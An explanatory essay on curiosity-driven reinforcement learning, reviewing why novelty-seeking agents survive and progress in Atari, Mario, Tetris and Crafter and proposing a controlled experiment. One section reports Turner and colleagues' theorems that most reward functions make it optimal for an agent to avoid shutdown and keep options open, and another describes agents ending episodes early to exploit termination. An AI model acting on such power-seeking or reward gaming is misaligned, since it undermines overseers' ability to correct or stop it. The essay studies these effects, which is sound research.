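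This is the same leak as in Breakout, because a constant +1 per step would also have taught the OP3 to stay upright. Groth and colleagues acknowledge this and describe avoiding "death" as a natural by-product of curiosity with a positive reward. The robot's early balance is therefore poor evidence of what curiosity does, but the early stop can't explain the many different movements the robot learned once it could stand.

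### Agents that avoid surprise

If curious agents avoided dying only because it returns them to familiar opening screens, an agent rewarded for familiar states should seek death. Berseth and colleagues built an agent with that reward. Their method, SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), fits a model p to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode and sets the reward for each new state s to log p(s), so familiar states earn the most.

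In one version of Tetris, the model records how often each position on the board has contained a block. If a position has been full 90% of the time, finding it full again contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11, while finding it empty contributes log 0.1, or about −2.3. The agent also receives the model's current parameters as input, so it can learn to create a stable situation and then maintain it.

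The Tetris board was 4 positions wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played almost perfectly and without dying, matching an agent that Berseth and colleagues trained directly to avoid death. Clearing rows keeps the board in a small set of familiar states, while an untidy stack keeps changing. The novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse during training.

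In two scenarios built on the game Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL learned to brace itself against the ground on a cliff, and it kept its footing on a pedestal while the simulation pushed it and threw boxes at it. The results are averages over 6 random seeds for Tetris and Doom and 12 for the humanoid.

Berseth and colleagues attribute the contrast to how unstable each environment is. They estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited, which measures how varied those states are, and compared it with the entropy under random play. The figures below are differences from random play, so a positive number means the agent visited more varied states.

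| Environment | Novelty-seeking agent (RND) | Surprise-avoiding agent (SMiRL) |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Carnival (Atari) | +20.4 | −23.1 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In Tetris and the two Doom scenarios, random play produces about as much variety as deliberate novelty-seeking. Pieces pile up and enemies shoot whatever the agent does, so keeping things calm takes skill. In Berzerk, keeping things calm takes almost no skill, but finding novelty does. In Carnival and Gravitar, a skilled agent can make the game either much more or much less varied than random play does.

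SMiRL and curiosity can also work together, because SMiRL measures surprise within one episode while standard curiosity measures novelty against all earlier experience. On the treadmill, which moves backward at 1 meter per second, the robot trained with SMiRL alone learned to jump forward but not to walk well. With an added novelty reward, the robot walked better and stayed on the treadmill longer. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent trained with SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the safe room. With a bonus for visiting rarely seen places, the agent learned to search for the doors, whose positions changed every episode, and accepted more surprise early on in exchange for much less later.

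SMiRL needed changes to the games to achieve its good record on survival. In Doom, the agents at first ended their episodes as soon as possible, which took them back to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to turn on "god mode", which makes the player invulnerable, so the agents learned to avoid damage that could not kill them. In Tetris, the agents stacked pieces in a single tower to finish quickly, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss and let the episode continue. Termination bias may also have contributed in Tetris, because the reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, and a short game is therefore penalized less than a long one.

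A separate humanoid test used episodes of fixed length. SMiRL had trouble with the treadmill but still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, so the agent's caution in those two tasks didn't depend on the episode ending after a fall.

The Doom result supports the boredom explanation because an agent that avoids novelty was drawn to the opening screens, which should put off an agent that seeks it. The result also shows that an agent can look careful in one setup and try to die in another, even though its reward is the same.

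### Inferring a motive from survival

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a general reason why many different rewards lead to survival. Citing Burda and colleagues, they note that in Atari games, avoiding death helps an agent both complete the game and satisfy its curiosity. They then prove that in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

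Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of ten situations, one of which is being dead, and each has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution. Death will have the highest reward only 10% of the time. An agent that plans for the long run will stay alive under the other 90% of reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with survival. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to Pac-Man, where optimal policies tend to avoid dying immediately even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

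Curiosity-only agents with a continuing return don't quite fit this argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that only a very particular reward function favors shutdown, because many models represent shutdown as a state that the agent stays in forever. The 2018 agents, however, start a new game after game over and can usually get back to where they were. In the invented example, dying reduces the agent's future reward by 36% at γ = 0.99 but only about 4% at γ = 0.999. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that when two states can reach each other in one step, the difference in the agent's power between them shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Their theorems also assume a fixed reward function, whereas a curiosity reward changes throughout training.

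These agents' survival depends heavily on how familiar the opening screens are. This could be tested by sending the agent to a level it has never seen after each game over. A curiosity-only agent should then start dying on purpose, while an agent that earns +1 per step and whose return ends at death should keep trying to survive. Burda and colleagues didn't run this experiment, but they found that agents avoided dying in games that always restarted in the same familiar place.

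## Why novelty often coincides with progress in games

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity-only agents often get further in games because of how people design them. Game designers, they write, "are very good at setting up curriculums to guide agents through the task." A curriculum here is a sequence of situations, each a little different from the last and usually a little harder. A player who follows it keeps running into new things, so an agent that looks for new things tends to follow it too. Familiar opening screens can explain why the agent tries to stay in a game, but it could do that for a long time in a safe corner without getting further.

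The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they wrote only that rewards and novelty are "perhaps often aligned" in environments designed by humans. They compare game designers to architects, urban planners and gardeners. They didn't test the idea, for example by comparing games that guide the player closely with games that don't. As it stands, the explanation is hard to check, because one could say that any game in which a curious agent does well has a good curriculum.

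### What a game needs

Four more specific conditions would produce the same effect, and each can hold or fail in a particular game:

- **New material lies behind obstacles.** If the player can see everything from the start, the forward model soon learns all of it, and the agent has no reason to improve.
- **Skill gets the player past the obstacles.** If waiting or luck were enough, looking for novelty wouldn't teach the agent to play.
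- **Failure leads back to familiar screens.** Otherwise the agent could find as much novelty by failing as by succeeding.
- **Scoring brings something new onto the screen, or lies on the way to it.** Otherwise a curiosity-only agent has no reason to score.

Even in a game that meets the conditions on obstacles, skill and failure, a curious agent would score poorly if most of the points came from repeating something the forward model already predicts well.

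### Super Mario Bros.

Each level of Super Mario Bros. runs from left to right, and the screen shows only a small part of it at a time. To see the next part, the player has to get past enemies and pits and, at the end of every fourth level, a boss. OpenAI describes the curiosity reward as "particularly well-aligned" with the aim of advancing through the levels, because the details of a newly found area are impossible to predict.

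Novelty and progress coincide partly because of how the researchers measured progress. In the study's released code, *wrappers.py* replaces the game's own points with the distance the screen has scrolled to the right. Only distance beyond the furthest point reached so far in the level counts, so going back over old ground adds nothing. New scrolling also brings new scenery, which is where the agent gets its curiosity reward, so this score and novelty were almost bound to rise together. The code also crops a strip off the top of each frame. According to Burge (2019), who replicated the Mario experiment independently, that strip contains only the score, the lives and the coin counter. The Mario results are therefore good evidence that curiosity gets an agent through the levels, but they don't show whether it also collects the points the game's designers chose to award.

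When Burda and colleagues trained their agent on 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128, it discovered 11 of the game's 32 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They compared the two settings after the same number of network updates, by which time the larger run had played 16 times as much. They present the result as evidence that a better learning algorithm would take a curious agent further, and explicitly do not claim that the agent learns from less play.

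More copies probably help because new territory gives a curiosity reward only until it becomes familiar. Suppose that a difficult jump succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and that every copy attempts it once per round. The chance that at least one copy lands the jump in a given round is 12% with 128 copies and 87% with 2,048, so the policy gets many more examples to learn from before the far side becomes familiar. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues describe these short-lived rewards as "stepping-stones to nearby novel states." In their experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on both score and curiosity also did better with more copies. The team kept the curiosity reward fading at the same rate regardless of the number of copies, so the improvement must have come from training the policy on more experience.

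Burge used only 8 copies and trained a new agent on each of 14 levels, for up to 350 hours of game time per level. The agents completed 8 of the levels. In level 1-2, Mario has to wait for enemies to clear a narrow passage, and the agent learned to pass consistently, which takes more than running to the right. The levels they failed include one with a gap that needs a very precise jump and another full of enemies that often killed the agent.

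Two more failures, levels 4-4 and 8-4, are more informative. In these levels Mario must follow a specific route, and in 4-4 a wrong turn sends him back to an earlier point. The condition on failure holds there, since a mistake returns him to familiar ground while the right route leads somewhere new. But running to the right, which reveals something new almost everywhere else, can show him the same corridor again, and a correct turn may look no different from a wrong one until he has gone further. A curriculum therefore also needs new material to come in small steps, which the four conditions leave out. Burge's results are only weak evidence for this, because if the six failures had fallen on levels at random, they would have included both of these levels about one time in six.

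### Breakout

In Breakout, the whole playing field is visible from the start, and novelty comes from what the player does to it. Each time the ball hits a brick, the brick disappears and the player scores. Burda and colleagues point out that the more bricks the ball hits in a row, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, and that running out of lives brings back the uniform wall the agent has seen many times.

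The number of possible brick patterns grows quickly with each hit. A row has 18 bricks, so a player who hits only the bottom row could leave 18 patterns after one hit, 153 after two, 816 after three and 8,568 after five. The agent will have seen the early patterns many times but will never have seen most of the later ones.

The forward model has to predict the features of the entire next screen, and it has had little training on screens that show an unusual wall. Its error can therefore be higher at every step while such a wall is on the screen, as well as at the moment of a hit, even though most of the wall stays the same from one step to the next. OpenAI reports that the curiosity reward spiked when the agent saw new configurations of bricks early in training, and again when it first cleared the level, after several hours.

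Of the three games, Breakout links points to novelty most directly, because breaking a brick both scores points and changes the pattern of the wall. Returning the ball takes skill, and each successful hit changes the wall only a little, so the agent progresses in small steps. The link may weaken once the agent plays well. Clearing the last brick brings up another full wall, which is the pattern the agent knows best. The sudden change is a surprise the first time, but after many repetitions the agent should have little reason to finish a wall and might earn more curiosity reward by leaving a few bricks standing.

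### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player needs keys to open doors, and some rooms can only be reached through those doors. Picking up a key also earns points. Burda and colleagues say the score of their curiosity-only agents rose during training, up to a point, because some of the events that earn points are necessary for getting into new rooms.

The key also breaks a long task into shorter ones. According to Burda and colleagues, an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps but gets out of the room only once every few million. The number of keys the player holds appears on the screen, so taking one makes a visible difference long before the door opens. An agent that found nothing new until it left the room would have very little to learn from. Picking up an object can itself earn a large reward. In the game for which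 the researchers plotted the RND reward, the agent passed through 17 rooms and opened two doors, and the large spike at the end came when it picked up a torch for the first time.

Seeking novelty stops working at the end of the level, where the last room is behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, so the player must leave two of the easier doors shut to save keys for the last two. Burda and colleagues found that their agent didn't get enough reward for saving keys to make it try this strategy, and it came across the solution only rarely.

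That agent also received the score, and the points for opening the easy doors don't shrink with repetition. For a curiosity-only agent, the easy doors would become less novel, so it would have less reason to open them. But it would still have to value a distant room it has never seen. In most of these experiments the discount factor for curiosity was 0.99, which reduces a reward 1,000 steps away to less than 0.01% of its size. The researchers conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time. The last two doors meet the conditions on obstacles, skill and failure, but the agent still mostly fails there, as it does in Mario's levels with a set route.

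### What game designers write about curiosity

Burda and colleagues cite four works on game design to support their explanation. None of these works studies learning agents, and they support different parts of the argument.

Greg Costikyan's book *Uncertainty in Games* (2013) argues that games need uncertainty to hold a player's interest. England's review, *Uncertainty in Games by Greg Costikyan*, goes through the kinds of uncertainty the book identifies. One is hidden information, which tends to encourage exploration. Mario's next screen and Montezuma's locked rooms are examples. Others are very different, such as an opponent's next move, whether the player's fingers are quick enough, or the roll of a die, which stays unpredictable however many times it is rolled. The book supports the idea that players enjoy not knowing what comes next, but it doesn't follow that finding out will move them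 forward in the game.

*MDA*, by Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek, lists eight kinds of experience that a game can aim for, including discovery, or "game as uncharted territory." Of the four games it describes in these terms, it lists discovery for The Sims and Final Fantasy, but not for Charades or the shooting game Quake. If these descriptions are right, novelty is a common aim of game design but far from a universal one.

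In *Why We Play Games*, Lazzaro (2004) separates curiosity from progress, which the curriculum explanation joins. Her company watched 30 adults play their favorite games. Some enjoyed what she calls Hard Fun, which comes from obstacles, goals and visible progress. Others enjoyed Easy Fun, which comes from curiosity and keeps the player's attention without a winning condition. The two often occur together. Five of the seven games she names as examples of Hard Fun are also on her list for Easy Fun, including Tetris and Halo. But these were people's favorites, and Lazzaro says the study was not designed to produce statistically significant results.

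The fourth work, *The role of Game Discourse Analysis and curiosity* (Wouters, van Oostendorp and colleagues, 2011), is the furthest from Atari. It deals with back story and foreshadowing in serious games, which are made for teaching or training. Designers use these storytelling devices deliberately to provoke curiosity. A hint that something terrible waits in the castle can draw a person onward, but the 2018 agents would process it only as a few more pixels.

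Koster, a designer whom Burda and colleagues don't cite, comes closer to their idea. In *Theory of Fun 10 Years Later*, Koster (2026) describes games as "systems built to help us learn patterns" and says that fun comes from mastering them. England, comparing the two designers, adds that for Koster a game stops being fun once the player fully understands it. The curiosity reward similarly shrinks as the agent learns to predict what happens next.

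Schmidhuber's theory of fun builds on his 1991 proposal to reward improvement in a model's predictions, whereas the 2018 agents were rewarded for prediction error itself. *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2010) calls this improvement fun and describes an agent that looks for things its model doesn't know yet but can easily learn. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) equates how interesting something is with the steepness of the learning curve. Suppose a model's error on a new room falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The 2018 agents would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for visiting it, while an agent rewarded for progress would earn 0.5 and then 0.25 as the error fell. Both would soon move on, but only the 2018 agents would keep watching rolls of a die, which stay unpredictable. If Koster is right that games consist mostly of patterns people can learn, the two rewards will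 usually favor the same behavior inside a game, which would help explain why such a crude version of curiosity did so well.

However, *Artificial Fun* (2016) points out that many novelties bore humans, and that what is fun for one person may bore another. This is less of a problem for the curriculum explanation than it might appear. The explanation doesn't need every novelty to be fun, but it does need the way forward to be full of novelty and the rest of the game to contain little that could distract the agent.

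### Design or side effect

Burda and colleagues can be read as claiming that designers deliberately reward curiosity. If designers do this, novelty should lead to progress in most things that people build for others to explore. A weaker claim is that games with a fixed route and locked content reward curiosity whether or not their designers intended it.

Mario's secret rooms support the first claim. Players can finish the game without them, and Burge reports that one lets the player skip most of level 1-1, so the designers evidently wanted to reward exploration. Breakout supports the second claim. Its designers decided that a brick should vanish when the ball hits it, and that rule produces thousands of different walls that nobody planned. Hunicke and colleagues would call the vanishing brick a mechanic, a component that the designer specifies, and the variety of walls a dynamic, which emerges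 during play.

Another reason old games contain few distractions is that most Atari cartridges held only a few kilobytes, which left little room for scenery that served no purpose. A modern game can include a forest of swaying trees that have nothing to do with winning.

The Game Boy games mentioned earlier are a problem for the stronger claim. Pokémon and Zelda are also carefully designed and reward exploration, but Ashok and colleagues consider them too complex to clear on curiosity alone. Deliberate design doesn't seem to be enough when progress depends on reading, remembering and planning. The weaker claim is enough to explain the successes in Mario, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, and it is safer to generalize from. It doesn't cover buildings or gardens, and it implies that novelty and progress should no longer coincide in a game without a route or locks.

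### An open field

In a hypothetical game, the player walks around a flat field of 100 by 100 squares, starting in the middle. Flowers and stones make every part of the field recognizable. The player earns a point for every step spent on one particular square, but that square looks ordinary and the screen shows no score. Nothing can block or kill the player, and after 1,000 steps the game starts again in the middle.

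A curiosity-only agent would probably explore this field well. Each part would be interesting at first, and the agent would move on as the interest wore off. It would cross the scoring square at some point but have no reason to stop there. Once the forward model could predict the whole field, the reward would be low everywhere, and the agent's route would depend on the small prediction errors that were left. If it spread its time evenly over the 10,000 squares, it would average 0.1 points per game. An agent trained on the score would walk straight to the scoring square and collect more than 900 points.

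Whether the curious agent beats a random player depends on where the scoring square is. After 1,000 random steps, a player is typically about 32 squares from where it started, so it spends much of the game near the start. If the scoring square is 5 squares from the start, the random player averages about 1 point per game, ten times as many as the curious agent. If the square is 40 squares away, the random player averages about 0.03, and the curious agent scores three times as much. The curious agent behaves the same way in both versions. The most similar case in the 2018 study is the Ant, which could also walk in any direction.

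Putting the conditions back should change what the agent learns. Suppose the scoring square is now in a walled garden that the player can see only from inside. To get in, the player must cross a series of moving bridges, each with a different view, and falling off returns the player to the middle of the field. The agent now has a reason to learn to cross the bridges, and while the garden is new it should walk over the scoring square fairly often. It still wouldn't stay there unless standing on the square kept changing the screen in ways the forward model hadn't learned, as hitting bricks does in Breakout.

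## Tests of the game-design explanation

The best evidence on whether game design makes novelty lead to progress is indirect, because it comes from researchers who were mostly studying other questions. It is also much better for some games than for others.

### Variety and score

If novelty and progress coincide, agents that see more varied screens should also score higher. Matusch, Ba and Hafner tested this in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), using recordings of seven agents. One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one trained on the score alone. Two trained on curiosity alone, one with the forward-model curiosity of the 2018 study and the other with RND. The last two used the same two methods with the score added.

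Each agent played 100 million frames of Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. Five of them also played 12 million frames of a Minecraft task that rewards chopping wood. This gave 26 pairs of agent and game and about 2.1 billion steps. To make so many screens comparable, the researchers shrank each one to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and treated identical results as the same screen. They then calculated the score per step and four other measures for each pair:

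- Human similarity is the number of distinct screens that both the agent and human players reached, divided by the number that either reached. If 30 screens out of 300 are shared, it is 0.1.
- Input entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of its time the agent spent on each screen. It is 0 for an agent that stays on one screen and ln 4, or about 1.39, for an agent that divides its time equally among four.
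- Information gain is the amount by which the agent's experience reduces uncertainty about which screen follows a given screen and action. The researchers counted each distinct transition once, however often it occurred.
- Empowerment is how much one can infer about the agent's last action from the screen that follows. If the agent uses two actions equally often and they always lead to different screens, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both lead to the same screen, it is 0.

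The table shows how strongly the last three measures correlate with human similarity and with score. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Measure | Human similarity, all games | Score, all games | Score, Breakout | Score, Seaquest | Score, Montezuma's Revenge | Score, Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
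| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

Across all the games, agents that saw more varied screens tended to score more. The correlation between this variety, measured as input entropy, and score was 0.54, so input entropy accounts for only about 29% of the variation in score, compared with 79% of the variation in human similarity. Seeking variety seems to take an agent to the places people go more reliably than it earns points. This fits the idea that games lead curious players along a common path, but it is weaker support for the idea that the points lie on that path.

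The correlations with score also depend heavily on the agent that did nothing. It earned no points and had the lowest input entropy in every game, which raises every correlation. In Minecraft, the other four agents had almost identical scores, so the correlation of 0.98 mostly reflects the difference between doing nothing and doing anything. Leaving out the idle agent and the random agent lowers the correlation between input entropy and score from 0.85 to 0.72 in Breakout, from 0.28 to −0.51 in Seaquest, and from 0.19 to −0.23 in Montezuma's Revenge. Among trained agents, higher input entropy therefore went with a higher score only in Breakout.

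Matusch and colleagues point out that the per-game correlations, which come from at most seven agents, are not statistically significant. The versions that exclude the two untrained agents use only five. The scores are easier to interpret and are given below in points per step, averaged over each agent's whole training.

| Agent | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | 0.155 | 0.0003 |
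| Forward model, curiosity only | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.0000 |
| RND, curiosity only | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.216 |
| Score only | 0.058 | 0.764 | 0.0003 |
| Forward model and score | 0.130 | 1.738 | 1.062 |
| RND and score | 0.074 | 1.099 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, both curiosity-only agents did better than the agent trained only on the score. This comparison somewhat favors curiosity because the score-only agent came from a different code library. In a fairer comparison, between agents that share code, adding the score nearly doubled the forward-model agent's result and slightly lowered the RND agent's. In both comparisons, agents lose fairly little by never receiving the score, as one would expect in a game where breaking bricks both earns points and makes new patterns.

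In Seaquest, the curiosity-only agents scored about as much as the random agent. The player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and carries divers to the surface. The game doesn't meet the condition that new material lies behind obstacles, because enemies and divers appear at random whatever the player does. An agent therefore needs little skill to find something it can't predict.

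Agents trained on the two kinds of curiosity got different results in Montezuma's Revenge. The curiosity-only RND agent scored only about 5% as much as the RND agent that also received the game's score. The forward-model agent scored nothing and had less in common with human players than the random agent did, even though it saw more varied screens. Because the researchers report one value per agent and game, this difference could come from the type of curiosity or from a lucky run. The difference does show that a game's design can't be the whole explanation, since both agents played the same game.

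Some of the measures are also fragile. Reducing the screen to 8 by 8 pixels can hide small objects that matter, and it can make a trivial change count as a new screen. In Minecraft the random agent had the highest input entropy, because moving the camera is enough to produce a different picture. The result for information gain depends on its definition. When Matusch and colleagues used the full count of each transition instead of counting it once, the correlation with score changed from 0.49 to −0.44 and the correlation with human similarity from 0.79 to −0.36. Two simpler formulas based on counts gave results close to the original ones, so the positive correlations hold under more than one definition, but not under every reasonable one.

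Human similarity also has problems as a measure. The human recordings have about 250,000 frames per Atari game, 400 times fewer than each agent's, and even the most humanlike agents in Breakout had a similarity of only 0.035. The researchers also don't know what instructions the players received. If the players were told to get a high score, the screens they reached would reflect their pursuit of points as well as their curiosity.

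### People and agents without a goal

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had people and curious agents play Crafter, the game Craftax Classic is based on, without giving them a goal. Crafter generates a new map for every game and records achievements, such as placing a table. Some achievements are possible only after others.

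The researchers analyzed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older. They watched a short video that explained the buttons but didn't mention any objective, and then played for up to 20 minutes with no score on the screen. The researchers trained two kinds of agent on intrinsic reward alone. NovelD earns reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar situations and uses RND to measure familiarity. APT earns reward for spreading its experience over as many different situations as possible. A third agent received reward for achievements and for staying healthy. Each of the three agents trained for a million steps with 13 random seeds, whereas 20 minutes of human play is about 6,000 steps.

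Adults outperformed both intrinsic agents on all five measures of exploration, which covered how many achievements each player unlocked, how far into the sequence of achievements they got, and how much of the map they visited. The agents needed over 100 times as much play as people to reach similar results. The agent rewarded for achievements beat the intrinsic agents on most measures and matched the adults on achievements per game.

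This result counts against a strong version of the game-design explanation. Crafter's achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can bring about, so they should be unusually easy to find by seeking novelty, but the curious agents still didn't get very far. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), which introduced Crafter, reported similar results. After a million steps without reward, an RND agent scored 2.0%, an agent that sought out what its world model was unsure about scored 2.1%, and a random agent scored 1.6%. The curious agents had learned something, since they occasionally made a stone sword or placed a furnace, which takes several earlier steps. Neither result is strong evidence about the 2018 method at its best, because the 2018 agents trained for far longer and with a different learning algorithm.

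Of the two agents compared with people, NovelD made less progress on most measures, though its play had about as much entropy and empowerment as that of the agent with the achievement reward. Apparently, an agent in an open game can experience as much variety as another without progressing as far.

Lidayan and colleagues also found that, among both adults and children, players with more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. Their definitions differ slightly from those of Matusch and colleagues. Empowerment is the most information that any mix of actions could carry about what happens next, based on what the player has already experienced. Information gain depends on how often the player has tried each action in each situation. A player can therefore score high on information gain by trying every action in every situation, even though most of those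 actions do nothing.

The researchers described each situation partly by what the player was carrying, so anyone who makes a new tool enters a new set of situations, and progress raises entropy almost by definition. This result therefore doesn't show that seeking entropy makes people good explorers. The order in which the measures rose is a bit more informative. Entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising, which suggests that novelty is a better guide at the start of a game than later on. The 2018 agents had only novelty to guide them throughout their games.

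People also had goals and prior knowledge that the agents lacked. Among the 10 children who talked to themselves enough for their speech to be analyzed, those who more often voiced a goal, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). And 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which Crafter closely resembles. An adult who has played Minecraft already knows that trees give wood and that tools can be made from it.

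### What a key looks like

A game guides players through its structure, such as a door that won't open without a key, and through its appearance, such as a key they can recognize. A person can use both, but an agent with no prior knowledge can use only the structure. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) separated the two by changing how a game looked without changing its layout or rules.

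Researchers built a platform game modeled on Montezuma's Revenge, with ladders, spikes, enemies, a key and a door, then made versions that hid different visual clues. A different group of 120 people played each version. They were told to finish quickly but not what the goal was. The original game took them 1.8 minutes on average. When plain colored blocks replaced the objects, the average was 4.3 minutes. When blocks also covered the rest of the platforms, so that players couldn't tell where the real objects were, it was 7.7 minutes. When all the visual clues were hidden at once, players wandered almost at random, taking an average of 20 minutes and dying an average of 40 times.

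The change also affected the order in which people did things. In the original game, nearly everyone took the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. Players still needed the key to open the door, but without its usual shape they no longer knew to look for it.

The researchers ran Pathak and colleagues' curiosity method on a smaller game, adding a reward for finishing. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to how long the agent took to finish. It took nearly twice as long only when platforms no longer looked like other platforms and ladders no longer looked like other ladders, probably because its image-processing network is built to treat similar patches of a screen alike. The averages include only runs in which the agent finished, so some versions of the game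 could have made it fail more often without affecting these figures.

These results narrow down which parts of game design help a curious agent. If an agent gets through a level just as fast when the key is drawn as a red square, it isn't relying on the designer's visual clues. It benefits from the level's layout and from objects of the same kind being drawn alike. The agent's indifference to most visual clues fits Burda and colleagues' comparison of game designers with architects and gardeners, whose layouts guide anyone who moves through them.

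Visual clues can even make people less curious. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues put a princess in plain view and hid rewards in the empty space around her. Thirty people went straight to the princess, and reaching her ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. A curious agent would probably have wandered too, so the clues a designer adds to help people finish a game can lead them past things that a curious agent would find.

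### A fruit fly in a random arena

All of these settings are games. Outside games, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained a simulated fruit fly on 20 different intrinsic rewards, including forward-model curiosity and RND. The fly explored arenas with three odor sources and 12 to 50 obstacles, all placed at random. Every tenth of a second, it chose to walk forward, turn, stop or groom. The arenas had no designed route, but the researchers did not set out to test curiosity without a designer.

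Researchers tested which reward makes a simulated fly behave most like a real one. After training, they put each simulated fly on a ball with its sight and smell switched off, to match an experiment in which nine real flies walked in the dark. They then compared it with the real flies on how often it turned left and right and whether its internal activity predicted the next turn. In 270 simulated minutes, the fly trained with RND never made a turn sharp enough to count. The fly trained with forward-model curiosity made 14,997 turns, all to the right. The real flies made 1,362 to the left and 2,424 to the right.

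This result is not good evidence that curiosity produces useless behavior outside games. A fly trained to find an odor source also turned only to the right in this test, although it had learned its task. Each method had only one training run, and walking blind on a ball is very different from exploring an arena. Above all, the comparison does not measure progress. Kutscher and colleagues could measure it in the arenas, where the odor sources already serve as a goal for the fly trained on a task. They could count how many sources the curious flies reached and compare that with the count for an untrained fly. If curiosity helps only where someone has arranged the route, the curious flies should have little or no advantage.

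### Other reasons for a high score

Even in Atari games, a curious agent could outscore a random player for reasons that have little to do with how the games are designed. One is that a random player sets a low standard. This can't explain the result in Breakout, where the curiosity-only agents of Matusch and colleagues scored about ten times as much per step as the random agent, but it could explain many narrower wins. In Seaquest, one of their curious agents scored 16% more than the random agent and the other scored 8% less. A count of games won, such as the 70% and 75% that Burda and colleagues report, gives a 16% lead the same weight as a tenfold one.

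Longer survival is harder to rule out. An agent that earns points at the same rate as a random player but lives five times as long scores five times as much per game. This may have happened in Seaquest, where Song and colleagues' forward-model agent scored about six times as much per game as a random player, while the agent in the recordings scored only 16% more per step. This is only weak evidence, because the two agents were trained differently and the per-step figure includes the early stages, before the agent had learned anything. But boredom with the opening screens would be enough to make an agent survive longer and score more per game, even if novelty and points were unrelated.

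Scoring per step removes the benefit of a longer game, which makes the tenfold lead in Breakout more impressive. The lead still isn't conclusive, because an agent trained only to stay alive would also raise its score per step in Breakout.

The choice of games also matters. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added four kinds of novelty bonus, including RND and forward-model curiosity, to a strong agent that learns from the score. They compared each version with the same agent without a bonus, which explored by occasionally taking a random action. In Montezuma's Revenge, three of the bonuses raised the average score to nearly 5,000 points, while forward-model curiosity did little better than the agents without a bonus. In six other games known for being hard to explore, the bonuses gave no visible advantage, and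 in Gravitar the agent without a bonus did clearly better. Across 60 games, losses in some roughly offset gains in a few others.

Those agents received the score, so the results don't transfer directly to curiosity-only agents. Where points are plentiful, an agent can learn from them without a bonus, even if seeking novelty would also raise its score. The games where the bonus lowered scores are more informative. A bonus that rewarded the same behavior as the score should rarely make an agent worse, though it might do so by making the total reward harder to learn. At the least, the results show that generalizing from Montezuma's Revenge, or from any three games, is risky. The 48 games in the 2018 study are a much better sample, but people designed all of them for sale, so the sample includes no undesigned environments for comparison.

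### A better experiment

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary a game's design while keeping everything else the same. They could give professional designers a fixed set of rooms, enemies, keys and doors, and ask for 50 levels that people would enjoy. A program could then build 50 more levels from the same pieces in random order, checking only that a player can finish them. A third set of 50 would have the same rooms but no locks or obstacles between them. If every room looks different, all three sets contain about the same amount to discover.

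In each level, the researchers would train a curiosity-only agent and a control agent that uses the same algorithm but receives a meaningless reward, such as one output of a fixed random network on the current screen. That reward varies from screen to screen but does not shrink as screens become familiar. Neither agent would see a score, since a changing number on the screen can be a novelty. Every game would last the same number of steps, and each death would send the player back to the first room, so neither agent could score more just by making the game longer.

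| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Designers deliberately lead players from one novelty to the next | The curious agent's lead over the control is largest in the designers' levels |
| Locks and obstacles are enough, whoever arranged them | The lead is about the same in the designers' levels and the random levels with locks, and smaller in the open ones |
| Any consistent behavior beats random play | The control agent does as well as the curious one in all three sets |

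Because the agents never see any points, researchers could decide where the points are after training. They could score recordings of the agents' play once by the designers' own rules and then a thousand times with the same number of points placed at random. A curious agent explores widely, so it should score fairly well under most of these rules. If designers put points where seeking novelty takes a player, the agent should score higher under the designers' rules than under nearly all of the random placements.

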